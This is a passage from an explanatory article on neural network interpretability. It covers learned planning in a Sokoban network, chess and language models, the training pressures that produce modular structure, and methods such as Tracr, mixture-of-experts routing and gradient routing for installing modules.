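2. **Extending.** Other filters carry the activation one square further in the same direction, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker filters add turns, so a path tends to go straight until something blocks it.
3. **Pruning.** Walls produce negative activations. The filters that extend paths also carry these negative values back along a path, which erases the dead end and lets another route grow.
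4. **Choosing.** Channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so a slightly stronger path soon wins.
5. **Acting.** A further set of channels picks out the move planned for the agent's current square and passes it to the output.

Some path channels hold moves that are more than about ten steps away. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the later push in one of these long-term channels until the earlier one is over.

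The researchers tested several of these stages by interfering with them. In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the filters through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. In another level, they changed the negative values at a wall to positive ones, and the network planned a route straight through the wall instead of backtracking.

They also tested where the network keeps its plan from one step to the next by erasing the stored values of selected channels, then letting the network recompute them from the current board.

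| Channels erased | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| A random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The 41.3% figure matters most because it compares equal numbers of channels. The other channels can still be important. Some of them hold the agent's next move, and erasing their memory does little harm because the network can recompute that move immediately. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed the final next-move channels directly, they controlled the agent's action 99.7% of the time.

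These results are clearer evidence of a mechanism than of a module. The path channels make up 59 of the network's 96 channels, and because the network has only one task, nobody can check whether damaging them spares an unrelated ability. A network that also had to learn a game that requires no planning would allow a proper test of dissociation.

The explanation is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 channels, which they consider not very useful. They also can't explain how the network decides to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the route the network chooses.

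The researchers found the same kind of solution in four more networks, which they trained from different random starts. All four had path channels and filters that extend paths, and most showed clear suppression between directions. The researchers identified the channels in these networks with an automatic method that agreed only moderately with their labels for the original network (an F1 score of 74%, where 100% is a perfect match). The replication is therefore stronger evidence for the general design than for the exact number of channels.

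Suppression between directions seemed to appear suddenly, after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Taufeeque and colleagues measured it with the index

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and "cross" is the average weight between directions. The index equals 1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, however small both are. It can therefore jump from −1 to 1 when two tiny weights change sign. The weights themselves went on growing long afterwards, so the suddenness comes at least partly from the measure.

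### Learned and built-in planning compared

Researchers disagree about whether to call this search. Bush and colleagues see a strong resemblance to parallel bidirectional search. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively doubted that the network compares complete plans by their value, because they could not find a value for each plan in its activations. Their later work found that routes compete and that the routes' activations act somewhat like values, but don't measure a route's length.

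The network predicts some consequences, such as a collision with a wall, but one experiment shows that it evaluates routes crudely. The researchers started it with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route because its activation was stronger. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, the network chose the shorter one. Normally it favours short routes only because they tend to connect first.

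| | MuZero | DRC |
|---|---|---|
| Form of search | A hand-written tree search that follows possible moves forward from the current position | Paths that grow from boxes and targets at the same time, with pruning and competition |
| Where the model of the game sits | In a separate, learned dynamics function | In the filters that extend paths and stop them at obstacles |
| What sets the depth of search | Mainly the number of simulations, which people choose | The number of ticks, which the agent can increase by pacing |
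| Larger boards | Not part of the 2019 tests; the search procedure could stay the same, but the learned functions might fail | Partial success: it solves zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares |
| Ease of inspection | The search tree records which moves it explored, but the hidden states have no fixed meaning | People can read the path channels, but only after long analysis, and some channels remain unexplained |

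DRC's output stage fits only boards of the original size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a simple probe to test larger ones. Long plans failed because the activation faded as the path grew. When they multiplied the filters that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 squares and one other design up to 40 by 40. Much stronger filters made the activity chaotic. Knowing the mechanism let them extend the ability without retraining, which is good evidence that their account is broadly right.

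Built-in search can make better use of much more time than learned planning can. In Go, MuZero matched a search that had a perfect model of the game, even with 10 seconds per move rather than the roughly 0.1 seconds it had in training. DRC's results get slightly worse after more than 16 waiting steps. On the hardest Sokoban levels, Guez and colleagues' best agent solved 80% in less than 48 minutes, while a hand-written tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% in ten hours.

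### How much the convolutional design helped

DRC started without a planner, but it did have built-in structure. An inventory like the one Marcus made for AlphaGo Zero would include a memory with a place for every square and filters that work the same way at every square. Both suit Sokoban, where a push moves a box to the next square and the rules are the same everywhere on the board. Once a filter can extend a path to the right in one corner, it can do so in the others.

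This help was substantial, since the agent solved 74% of levels instead of 99% when Guez and colleagues replaced the convolutional memory with an ordinary one. Repetition within each move may be less important, because Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues also found evidence of plans in a feed-forward convolutional network. None of this shows that a network without a map-like design would learn to plan in Sokoban, or would do so in the same way.

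The design still left most of the mechanism to training. The channels for directions, the filters that grow paths from both ends, and the negative values that erase dead ends all emerged without being specified.

### Look-ahead in chess networks

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally combines a neural network with a built-in tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer without convolution that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They gave it about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker version could not.

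For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then used activation patching on one square at a time. Replacing the tenth-layer activations of the square where the player's following move would land, two turns ahead counting the opponent's reply, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential square had an average effect of 0.55. A probe identified the landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a copy of the network with random weights.

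This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions, though Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that the network considers several lines of play and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position.

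People supplied more of Leela's look-ahead ability than they did in Sokoban. Leela's network learned from the results of tree searches by an earlier version, so a built-in planner produced its training examples. The input also encodes which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move. Nobody specified the look-ahead inside the network, but its training rewarded imitating a planner.

The network can also look ahead and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, it chose the right move at an intermediate layer but a wrong one at the end. Look-ahead was working normally, but later layers shifted the choice towards safer moves, often away from a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to counter this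 shift, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks the mechanism for finding the right one.

### Planning ahead in language models

Language models may also prepare for a word that comes much later. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. The model was given the first line of a couplet, about someone grabbing a carrot, and ended the second line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity that represented "rabbit" at the end of the first line, the model often ended the second line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it.

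Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call something planning only if the model represents a later word in a way that causes it to appear, and the same representation shapes the words before it. For example, the model needs to have "accountant" ready to choose "an" over "a" after "Someone who handles financial records is". Among five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights, only the largest chose "an" reliably. Switching off its features for the coming noun made it less reliable at choosing "an".

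The evidence from rhymes is more mixed. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models by adding a vector at the end of the first line that pushed the models towards another rhyme. The rhyme usually changed, and so did the words leading up to it. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and present even in models with a billion weights.

That conclusion is probably too strong, because many of the changes were made at the last word of the first line. A model can use that word directly when it produces the rhyme, so changing the activations there can change the rhyme even if the model has planned nothing. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore tested the line break separately. In the largest model of each of three families, probes could detect the coming rhyme there. But replacing the activations at the line break redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where it worked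 in up to 63% of attempts. It had almost no effect in the others, including a model with 70 billion weights. Ma and Rui traced most of Gemma's effect to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyming word to the line break.

Maar and colleagues have better evidence from a test that removes the first line and the last word of the second. When a model completed the remaining text, it chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words were written to lead to it. Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test after steering Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme, and found that the new wording did not make that rhyme more likely. They think these models mostly write the line first and look back for the rhyme near its end. The tests differ enough that both results could be right.

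All these open models are far weaker than the best current ones, so they provide little evidence about how much the best models plan. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning, because the next word always comes from the training text, even when the model's own choice would have spoiled the sentence. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, as it does in Sokoban, where one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

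## What makes modules form during training

The Sokoban network developed separate channels for different directions, although nobody rewarded it for doing so. Training produces such a division only if the division lowers the loss or something else about the training favours it.

### Interference and sharing

The simplest reason to separate two jobs is interference. Suppose two tasks depend on the same weight w, and one needs it at +1 while the other needs it at −1. If each task's loss is the squared distance from the value it needs, the total is:

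L = (w − 1)² + (w + 1)²

At w = 0, the first task's gradient is −2 and the second's is +2. These gradients cancel, so training stops with a loss of 1 on each task and neither solved. With two weights, training can set one to +1 and the other to −1, which solves both tasks if each uses its own weight.

*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) applies similar reasoning to gene networks. An organism may need a new pattern of gene activity in one part of the body without losing the old pattern elsewhere, and modules keep the two patterns from interfering with each other.

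Sharing a weight is better when the tasks need similar values for it. If they need w₁ and w₂, the best shared weight is halfway between them, and sharing adds (w₁ − w₂)²/2 to the total loss. That is 2 in the example above, but only 0.02 if the tasks need 1 and 0.8. A second weight may not be worth adding for so small a gain, and a shared weight can learn from both tasks' data. *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (2023) cites networks that learned many tasks and formed modules for steps that several tasks share. Damaging one of these modules affected only the tasks that used it.

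Interference doesn't force a network to use separate units. A large network can mix two signals in its early layers and unmix them later, or keep them in different subspaces of the same units, as Saha and colleagues found. The conditions that favour separate units are narrower. Johnston and Fusi (2026) report in *When and why modular representations emerge* that groups of specialised units formed for complex behaviour, such as responding differently in different contexts, only when the network's input varied in few independent ways. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that in networks that save energy and can't have negative activations, the range of the variables matters more than their statistical independence.

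### Changing goals and costly connections

One proposed cause of modules is a goal that keeps changing while its parts stay the same. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested this in 2005 with simulated evolution. In one standard task from this research, a network receives eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and certain patterns count as objects. The goal alternates between reporting whether both sides contain an object and reporting whether at least one does. When the goal switches, a network with a detector for each side only has to change how it combines their outputs.

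Networks evolve modules and adapt quickly under such goals, whereas under a fixed goal they become tangled and adapt slowly. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. But it is unclear how many natural environments change in this way, or whether they change often enough. Language models don't usually train on alternating goals. They have to handle many kinds of text with one set of weights, which is closer to the gene network that needs several patterns at once.

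Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, showed that modules can evolve under a fixed goal if selection penalises connections. Their networks had to report whether there was an object on both sides. In each generation, the better networks left more copies, with random mutations. One treatment selected only for correct answers. The other also favoured networks whose connections had a small total squared length, but applied this criterion only a quarter of the time.

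| Result | Correct answers only | Correct answers and cheap connections |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (Q) after 25,000 generations | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in different modules | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

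To explain the difference, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at every combination of connection penalty and modularity. They found networks with perfect accuracy throughout this range, both modular and non-modular, so selecting for accuracy alone did not favor modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest penalty were modular. Penalizing connections therefore pushes the population towards modular networks, and having fewer connections to get right may also explain the higher accuracy.

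The effect remained when the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs (Q = 0.35), so it didn't come only from keeping neighbouring pixels together. But the wiring penalty also raised Q somewhat on a task that needs all eight pixels at once and has no separate parts. The penalty can therefore produce groups without a matching division of labour, much like the groups that Filan and colleagues found in networks that had memorised random labels. The networks in the wiring experiments were tiny and changed by random mutation rather than gradient descent.

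### Noise that grows with activity

Noise can favour modules in networks trained by gradient descent. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained a small network to turn four input numbers into four outputs, each a different function of one of the inputs. The ideal modular solution is four separate channels. Without noise, training found solutions that mixed the inputs and then separated them again.

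The researchers then added random noise to each unit, with a variance of σ²|h|^α, where h is the unit's activation and σ sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0, every unit gets the same noise variance. When α is 1, the variance grows in proportion to activity, as it roughly does in some real neurons, and when α is 2, it grows with the square of activity. Four clear channels formed when α was 1 or 2, but not when it was 0.

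The mathematics is simplest for a network with one hidden layer. A connection with weight W multiplies the noise it carries by W, and so multiplies its variance by W². Adding up the connections to the output gives the expected extra loss:

ΔL = σ² Σ W²|h|^α

With α = 0, the activity drops out and leaves σ² Σ W², an L2 penalty based on the sum of the squared weights. This doesn't discourage mixing. One weight of 1 adds the same penalty as two weights of about 0.71, because 0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1. With α above 0, the loss also depends on how active the units are. Qian and colleagues found that a penalty of this form, without actual noise, also produced modules. It led units to respond to particular inputs, which reduced the total activity.

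The activation function also affects whether modules form. A network without a nonlinear function stayed tangled even with α = 2, and ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, encouraged modules more than tanh did. Similarly, Saha and colleagues found many more specialised units in networks with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, than in networks with tanh.

Stronger noise gave cleaner channels but larger errors, and the amount of training data needed to find the channels grew exponentially with the number of separate parts in the task. Noise therefore poorly explains how a system could form dozens of modules, unless the system has a great deal of data or learns the modules a few at a time.

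### A penalty on weights

A more direct way to discourage unnecessary connections is to add their size to the loss. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) did this in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, using a network with three hidden layers of 300 units. The network received two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and applied five rules to them at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). It kept the last seven bits of each answer. Each rule had its own output units, but all five shared the hidden layers. The loss was the average error on the rules plus an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute values of the weights.

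After training, the researchers extracted a subnetwork for each rule:

1. They set one weight at a time to zero and measured how much each rule's output changed.
2. For each rule, they selected the quarter of the weights in each layer with the largest effects, leaving out any with almost no effect.
3. They set all the other weights to zero and tested what remained on all five rules.

Each subnetwork kept most of the accuracy on its own rule and lost more on the others. To measure specialisation, Shi and colleagues took each selected weight and calculated the share p of its total effect that fell on each rule:

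score = (Σ p² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight that affects only one rule scores 1, one that affects all five equally scores 0, and one that affects two equally scores 0.375. The researchers then averaged the scores, counting influential weights more heavily. In the deepest block of hidden weights, the median ended at 0.277 without the penalty, 0.481 at strength 1 and 0.883 at strength 5. Doubling the strength to 10 brought no further gain (0.874).

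Specialisation at strength 5 rose from 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.883 after 5,000. It was always weakest in the first block. All five rules start from the same two numbers, so they can share early processing. The last block leads to output units that the researchers had already separated by rule, so part of its high score may reflect the layout of the outputs.

The subnetworks were also less separate than a score of 0.883 suggests. Shi and colleagues counted correct bits and divided by the intact network's accuracy. Guessing gets roughly half the bits right, so a subnetwork that had lost a rule entirely would still score about 50% or more. In another experiment, they gave one rule at a time five times the usual weight in the loss. Even in the most selective conditions, subnetworks were only 16 to 19 percentage points better on their own rule than on the others.

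That experiment also showed both sharing and interference. Emphasising ab or a(a + b) improved the network's accuracy on all five rules. Emphasising either square improved accuracy on that rule but lowered average accuracy on the others. Emphasising addition lowered accuracy even on addition, so giving a task priority doesn't reliably improve it or give it a more separate module.

### Why L1 worked better than L2

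Shi and colleagues compared the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty of the same nominal strength. L2 left larger subnetworks, which were less accurate on their own rules and less specialised in the deeper blocks. This is because L1 pushes a weight towards zero with the same force however small the weight is, while L2 pushes less as the weight shrinks.

Suppose that increasing a weight slightly above zero would reduce the task loss at a rate of 0.1. An L1 penalty of 0.2|w| grows faster, at a rate of 0.2, so the weight goes to exactly zero. An L2 penalty of 0.2w² grows at a rate of 0.4w, which matches the task's 0.1 at w = 0.25, so the connection remains. Many such weak connections can link every rule to every part of the network. The L1 penalty is also larger when a signal is spread out, since two weights of 0.71 sum to 1.42, compared with 1 for a single weight of 1.

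Shi and colleagues support this explanation by proving that an L1 penalty can recover the right set of connections for each task. The proof applies to a simplified linear model, and only when the useful connections are strong enough and easy to tell apart from the useless ones. The proof makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't guarantee that it occurs in a real network.

### Recombining the parts

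A subnetwork that performs addition should add numbers other than the original inputs. Shi and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the fifth rule from the subnetworks for simpler rules, without retraining. In one version, the addition subnetwork calculated a + b, and the multiplication subnetwork multiplied the result by a. In the other, separate subnetworks calculated a² and ab, and the addition subnetwork added them.

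At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, both versions matched or exceeded the intact network's accuracy on a(a + b). This is good evidence that the extracted parts carry out usable calculations, because the second step had to process numbers that came from another part.

The result doesn't show that the penalty made reuse possible, because recombination also worked without it, though with much larger parts. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the intact network already has separate outputs for addition and multiplication, and running the whole network twice would presumably give a similar result. The researchers chose the order of the steps and passed the numbers between them, so the experiment doesn't show that the network combines its own parts in this way.

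### Competition

Modules can also form without a task to divide up. Grid cells, which help animals navigate, fire in a repeating triangular pattern as an animal moves. They come in distinct groups, each with its own spacing, although the cells' properties may change smoothly along the brain tissue. MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes a model published in *Nature* in February 2025 by Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete. In the model, a smooth gradient in the cells and competition between neighbours together produce groups with sharp boundaries.

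The researchers call this peak selection. No gene has to mark the boundaries between groups, and the number of groups stays the same if the whole system grows. Peak selection is therefore another possible origin for modules, besides inborn plans and learning. WWNeuRise's *Self-organized formation of discrete grid cell modules from smooth gradients*, the summary of a talk from the same laboratory, contrasts such spontaneous dynamics with both genetic instruction and extensive learning. But the mechanism needs neighbours and a gradient, and the units in an ordinary artificial network have no physical positions. The groups also do the same kind of job at different scales, so the model explains sharp boundaries better than it explains why language and arithmetic would separate.

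Designers can set up competition in an artificial network on purpose. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of 512 units into four blocks. For each image, only the block with the strongest activity stayed on. They added two terms to the loss:

L = L_task + 0.1 × (average uncertainty about the block for each image − evenness of use across all images)

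Both quantities in the brackets are entropies. The first is low when each image activates one block much more than the others, and the second is high when the images as a whole activate all four blocks equally. Without the second term, one block could take over, because a block that responds slightly more gets more images, learns more from them and then responds even more.

Images of similar things ended up in the same block, even though the choice of block never used their labels. On a set of 100 categories, two categories from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a block about three times as often as expected by chance. Knowing an image's category gave 0.65 nats of information about its block, out of a possible 1.39, compared with 0.04 in an ordinary network. Accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary network.

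The removal tests are less clear. Switching off a block lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on the categories that mostly used it and by 11.4 on the others, a gap of 11.0. In the ordinary network, where the researchers had only marked out blocks, the gap was 10.6. The difference between the networks was clear only in the next layer, where the gaps were about 18 and 7 points. Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the same two terms but all the blocks switched on. Its blocks specialised too, but they worked poorly alone because each depended on the rest.

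Their results also support the idea that early layers benefit from sharing. Forcing a choice of block in the first of the three layers they tested reduced accuracy by 1.6 points according to the paper's table, or 3.0 according to its text. Forcing the choice in the two later layers raised accuracy slightly.

Like the mixture-of-experts model EMO, this is a borderline case between an emergent module and an installed one. Rossigneux and Haroun set the number of blocks and their rough positions, and added the pressure for the blocks to separate, but they did not specify that any block should handle dogs.

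### Function can separate before wiring

In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) investigated whether activity or wiring separates first. They divided the 40 units of a recurrent network into two groups and penalised mutual information, which is how much information the activity of one group carries about the other's. The network had to remember two independent bits. They calculated the modularity score Q from the correlations between units' activity to measure functional modularity, and from the weights to measure structural modularity.

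Functional modularity rose quickly in the first 300 of 1,000 training steps, while structural modularity rose more gradually. Their final averages were 0.30 and 0.11, respectively. The timing comes only from the 10 of 20 runs in which the wiring clearly separated. In a typical failed run, one group did nearly all the computation and the other produced mostly random activity, which also keeps a penalty on shared information low.

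The order was the same on a second task, separating two mixed signals. Tomoda and colleagues think functional specialisation probably drives the reorganisation of the wiring. However, their set-up favours that result, because the penalty acts directly on activity and only indirectly on the wiring. Training changes only the weights, so some weights must change before the activity can, but the separation in the wiring became large enough for Q to detect only after the functional specialisation.

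The results still show that function can separate with very little separation in the wiring. Removing an L2 penalty on the second task left functional modularity at about 0.38 but reduced structural modularity from 0.088 to 0.013. Béna and Goodman found the reverse, fairly separate wiring with little specialisation, so neither the presence nor the absence of separate wiring is a reliable guide to whether function is separated.

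The L2 penalty seems to help here, although it failed to produce modules in the noise experiments. It probably helps because another penalty had already made the two groups independent. The connections between them then did little for the task, so L2 could shrink them.

### From small networks to large language models

Ordinary training of large language models does not penalise mutual information or connection length. It usually includes weight decay, which works much like an L2 penalty, but Shi and colleagues found L2 the least effective penalty, and Qian and colleagues found that its equivalent, additive noise, produced no modules. Han and colleagues nevertheless found that large language models use partly different units for language and several kinds of reasoning. At least some specialisation can therefore arise without explicit pressure towards sparse or separate parts.

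Interference is the most plausible cause of modules in language models. A model has to predict the next token in both a poem and a page of algebra with the same weights, and changes that help with one may hurt the other. It may also help that language models normally use relatives of ReLU rather than tanh in their feed-forward layers, and that they train on enormous amounts of text, which may partly meet the need for data that Qian and colleagues found. Training on small random batches also adds noise, but to the weight updates rather than the units' activity, so the mathematics of activity-dependent noise doesn't apply directly.

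We also have good reasons to expect less separation in language models. Most of the small networks had tasks with obvious parts, and many had separate inputs or outputs for each part. A language model reads and writes everything through the same tokens, and a single sentence may need grammar, facts and an understanding of what someone believes. Text also varies in many ways, whereas Johnston and Fusi found specialised groups only with simpler input. If their result carries over, language models should often separate jobs by subspace rather than by unit.

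The model closest to a language model in these experiments is a tiny transformer that Shi and colleagues trained on their five arithmetic rules. They could extract selective subnetworks from it too, although how selective they were varied between rules. The transformer architecture therefore doesn't prevent such subnetworks from forming, but this model processed only two input tokens at a time, had separate outputs for the rules and was trained with an L1 penalty.

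A better test would train several copies of a small language model on the same text, some with an L1 penalty or activity-dependent noise and some without, and then run Han and colleagues' overlap and removal tests. The models would have to be matched on overall loss, because a penalty that makes a model worse at everything could also change which units matter. If the penalised models separated their work much more, the mechanisms from small networks would also operate on language. Interference or the structure of the text would be the better explanation if all the models separated their work equally.

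## Ways to install a module on purpose

Sparse weights, noise and competition encourage a network to divide its work among modules, but they don't let designers choose what a module will do or where it will be. Choosing these requires more direct methods, which differ in how much they leave to training.

| Method | What people fix | What training decides | How people check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
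| Writing the weights | Every weight | Nothing | Compare the network's output with the program's |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | The number of experts and how many process each token | Which tokens each expert gets and what it does with them | Remove experts, or look for what predicts their use |
| Experts with assigned jobs | The number of experts and a starting job for each | How each expert does its job, and whether it keeps it | Remove one expert and test every job |
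| Gradient routing | Which data may change which weights | What those weights learn | Remove the chosen weights, then try to retrain the ability |

### Writing the weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without training. The programs are written in a language called RASP. Tracr turns instructions that change the value at each position separately into feed-forward layers, and instructions that combine values from several positions into attention heads.

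One example program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". On the text "xacx" it works as follows:

1. Write 1 for each token that is "x" and 0 for any other, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. At each position, select that position and all the earlier ones.
3. Average the selected values, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

To compile the program, Tracr works out every value that each step could produce and translates the steps into blocks that its designers prepared by hand. It then assigns the blocks to layers and gives every variable its own direction in the network's activations. Step 1 becomes a lookup table in a feed-forward layer, and steps 2 and 3 become a single attention head. The network represents each token with 14 numbers. Twelve describe the input, one records whether the token is "x", and one holds the fraction. Because attention and feed-forward layers have to alternate,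 the network also has two layers that do nothing, an attention layer at the start and a feed-forward layer at the end.

A network like this is useful for testing analysis tools because researchers can check a tool's explanation against a known answer, which they usually can't do with a trained network. A method that traces the counting to the first attention layer is wrong, because that layer is idle. A probe could detect whether a token is "x" even before step 1, because the input already identifies the token, so success at that point doesn't show that the network has calculated anything.

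But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a tool could pass this test and still fail on a real model. Lindner and colleagues made theirs less tidy by training a projection that compressed the activations into fewer dimensions, with the other weights frozen. The compressed networks dropped unneeded information and made less important variables share directions. A bigger limitation is that someone has to write the program. People can write programs for counting, sorting or checking brackets, but nobody knows how to write one for understanding a novel.

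### Why an expert doesn't get a topic from its name

A mixture-of-experts model has separate parts from the start, which makes it look like an easy place to install a module. But designers usually fix only the number of experts and how many of them run for each token. The router calculates

scores = P × h

where h is the list of numbers that represents the token and P is a matrix with one row for each expert. The experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds their outputs together, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Calling one of them "the medical expert" changes none of this.

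Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that a router of this kind has to give similar scores to tokens that the model represents similarly. The tokens an expert gets therefore depend on how the model arranges its representations, and that arrangement needn't follow the subjects people have names for.

Training can also work against topics. To stop a few experts from taking over, as a block could in Rossigneux and Haroun's network, designers add a load-balancing term to the loss:

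L = N × Σ fᵢpᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is how often the router picks expert i, and pᵢ is the average probability it gives that expert. With eight experts and one expert per token, the term is 1 if the experts share the tokens evenly and 8 if one expert gets them all. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) describes what happens when designers calculate the term over a small batch of text. If most of the batch is about one subject, such as medicine, the term pushes the router to spread medical tokens over all eight experts. Some newer models calculate the balance over a much larger and more varied batch, or adjust the router without adding anything to the loss. Both methods leave experts freer to specialise by subject.

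Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, suggest another reason for experts to take on mixed work. Unrelated subjects rarely appear in the same text, so they can share an expert with little interference. To see what experts respond to, they used sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a layer's activity as a few active features from a large set. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would pick it and grouped them by meaning, using about 50 clusters. An expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average in one model and 10.8 in another.

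Lasy and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that each expert has one coherent topic, because they say such an expert's features would fall into a single cluster. That test is too strict, since a broad topic such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters. Chance is a fairer comparison, and 20 features scattered at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters. The experts are more coherent than that but still cover a wide mixture of topics.

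Removing experts gives similar results. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested Command A+, a model with 218 billion weights and 128 experts per layer. They picked out six families of 16 experts that the router favoured for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code or general questions, and registered their predictions before removing any. A family counted as a module only if removing it damaged performance on its own subject more than removing random experts did, and if the damage to any other subject was at most a third of the damage to its own.

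Only the Arabic family clearly passed. Removing it raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80 nats, making the model about six times as uncertain about each token, and raised the loss on English by 0.43 nats. The Spanish and mathematics families passed on the raw numbers but failed once Salomone and colleagues allowed for sampling error. The mathematics family looked selective when they measured the probability of correct solutions but not when they measured accuracy, though they tested accuracy on only 25 mathematics problems.

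The true separation may be higher than this. Salomone and colleagues appear to have removed the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, but expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next, so a module made up of differently numbered experts in different layers would be easy to miss.

### Giving experts jobs in advance

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, assigned the jobs themselves. They copied every layer of a trained language model four times and matched the copies to four networks in the human brain: one for language, one for logic and other demanding problems, one for social reasoning, and one that they linked to knowledge of the world. A router sends each token to one copy in each layer. Training had three stages:

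1. Another model labelled each sentence in 3,055 worked answers with the expert it belonged to, and each expert trained on its own sentences.
2. The researchers froze the experts and trained the router on the same answers.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples, with the router free to choose.

The experts largely kept their specializations through the third stage, even though that stage was by far the longest and had no labels to enforce the division. In models with 1 and 3 billion weights, removing the logic expert caused large drops on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved the scores. Removing the language expert caused large drops on every test. That expert does much of the early processing for all subjects, so it isn't a module for one kind of question.

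AlKhamissi and colleagues also ran tests that neuroscientists use to locate these networks in people. The test for demanding problems mostly picked out units in the logic expert. The language test picked out the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The social test was weak at finding the social expert, but it has only ten pairs of texts, so this result may be little evidence about the model.

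The models with assigned jobs matched or beat a version trained on the same data with four copies per layer and no assigned jobs. The clearest gains were in one of the smaller models, and nobody has shown that the method works beyond 3 billion weights. The evidence from removing an expert is also limited, because each expert began as a copy of a complete layer, with all its knowledge of grammar, arithmetic and people. Training gave the copies different work, but it didn't require the social expert to lose its knowledge of arithmetic.

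### Gradient routing

Designers can also leave the network's calculation alone and control only what it learns from each example. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, call this method gradient routing. In its simplest form, it adds one factor to the usual update:

w ← w − η·m·∂L/∂w

The factor m is 1 if a training example may change a given weight and 0 if it may not. To keep knowledge of biology in one part of the network, a designer divides the network into a general part and a biology part, and sets m to 0 for the general part whenever the example is about biology. Both parts still help produce the answer.

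Suppose the network's output is the sum of the outputs of the general part and the biology part. After training on general text, the general part outputs 1, and the right output for a biology text is 3. The mask keeps the general part from changing on this text, so the biology part learns to output the missing 2. If someone later removes the biology part, the network's output falls back to 1. Without the mask, both parts would have changed by the same amount, with the general part rising to 2 and the biology part to 1, so removing the biology part would have left half of the new knowledge in the network.

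Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the method on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilds them. They trained the top half of this code only on the digits 0 to 4, and the bottom half only on 5 to 9. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild every digit from the bottom half alone. It succeeded with 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for all the digits from 0 to 4.

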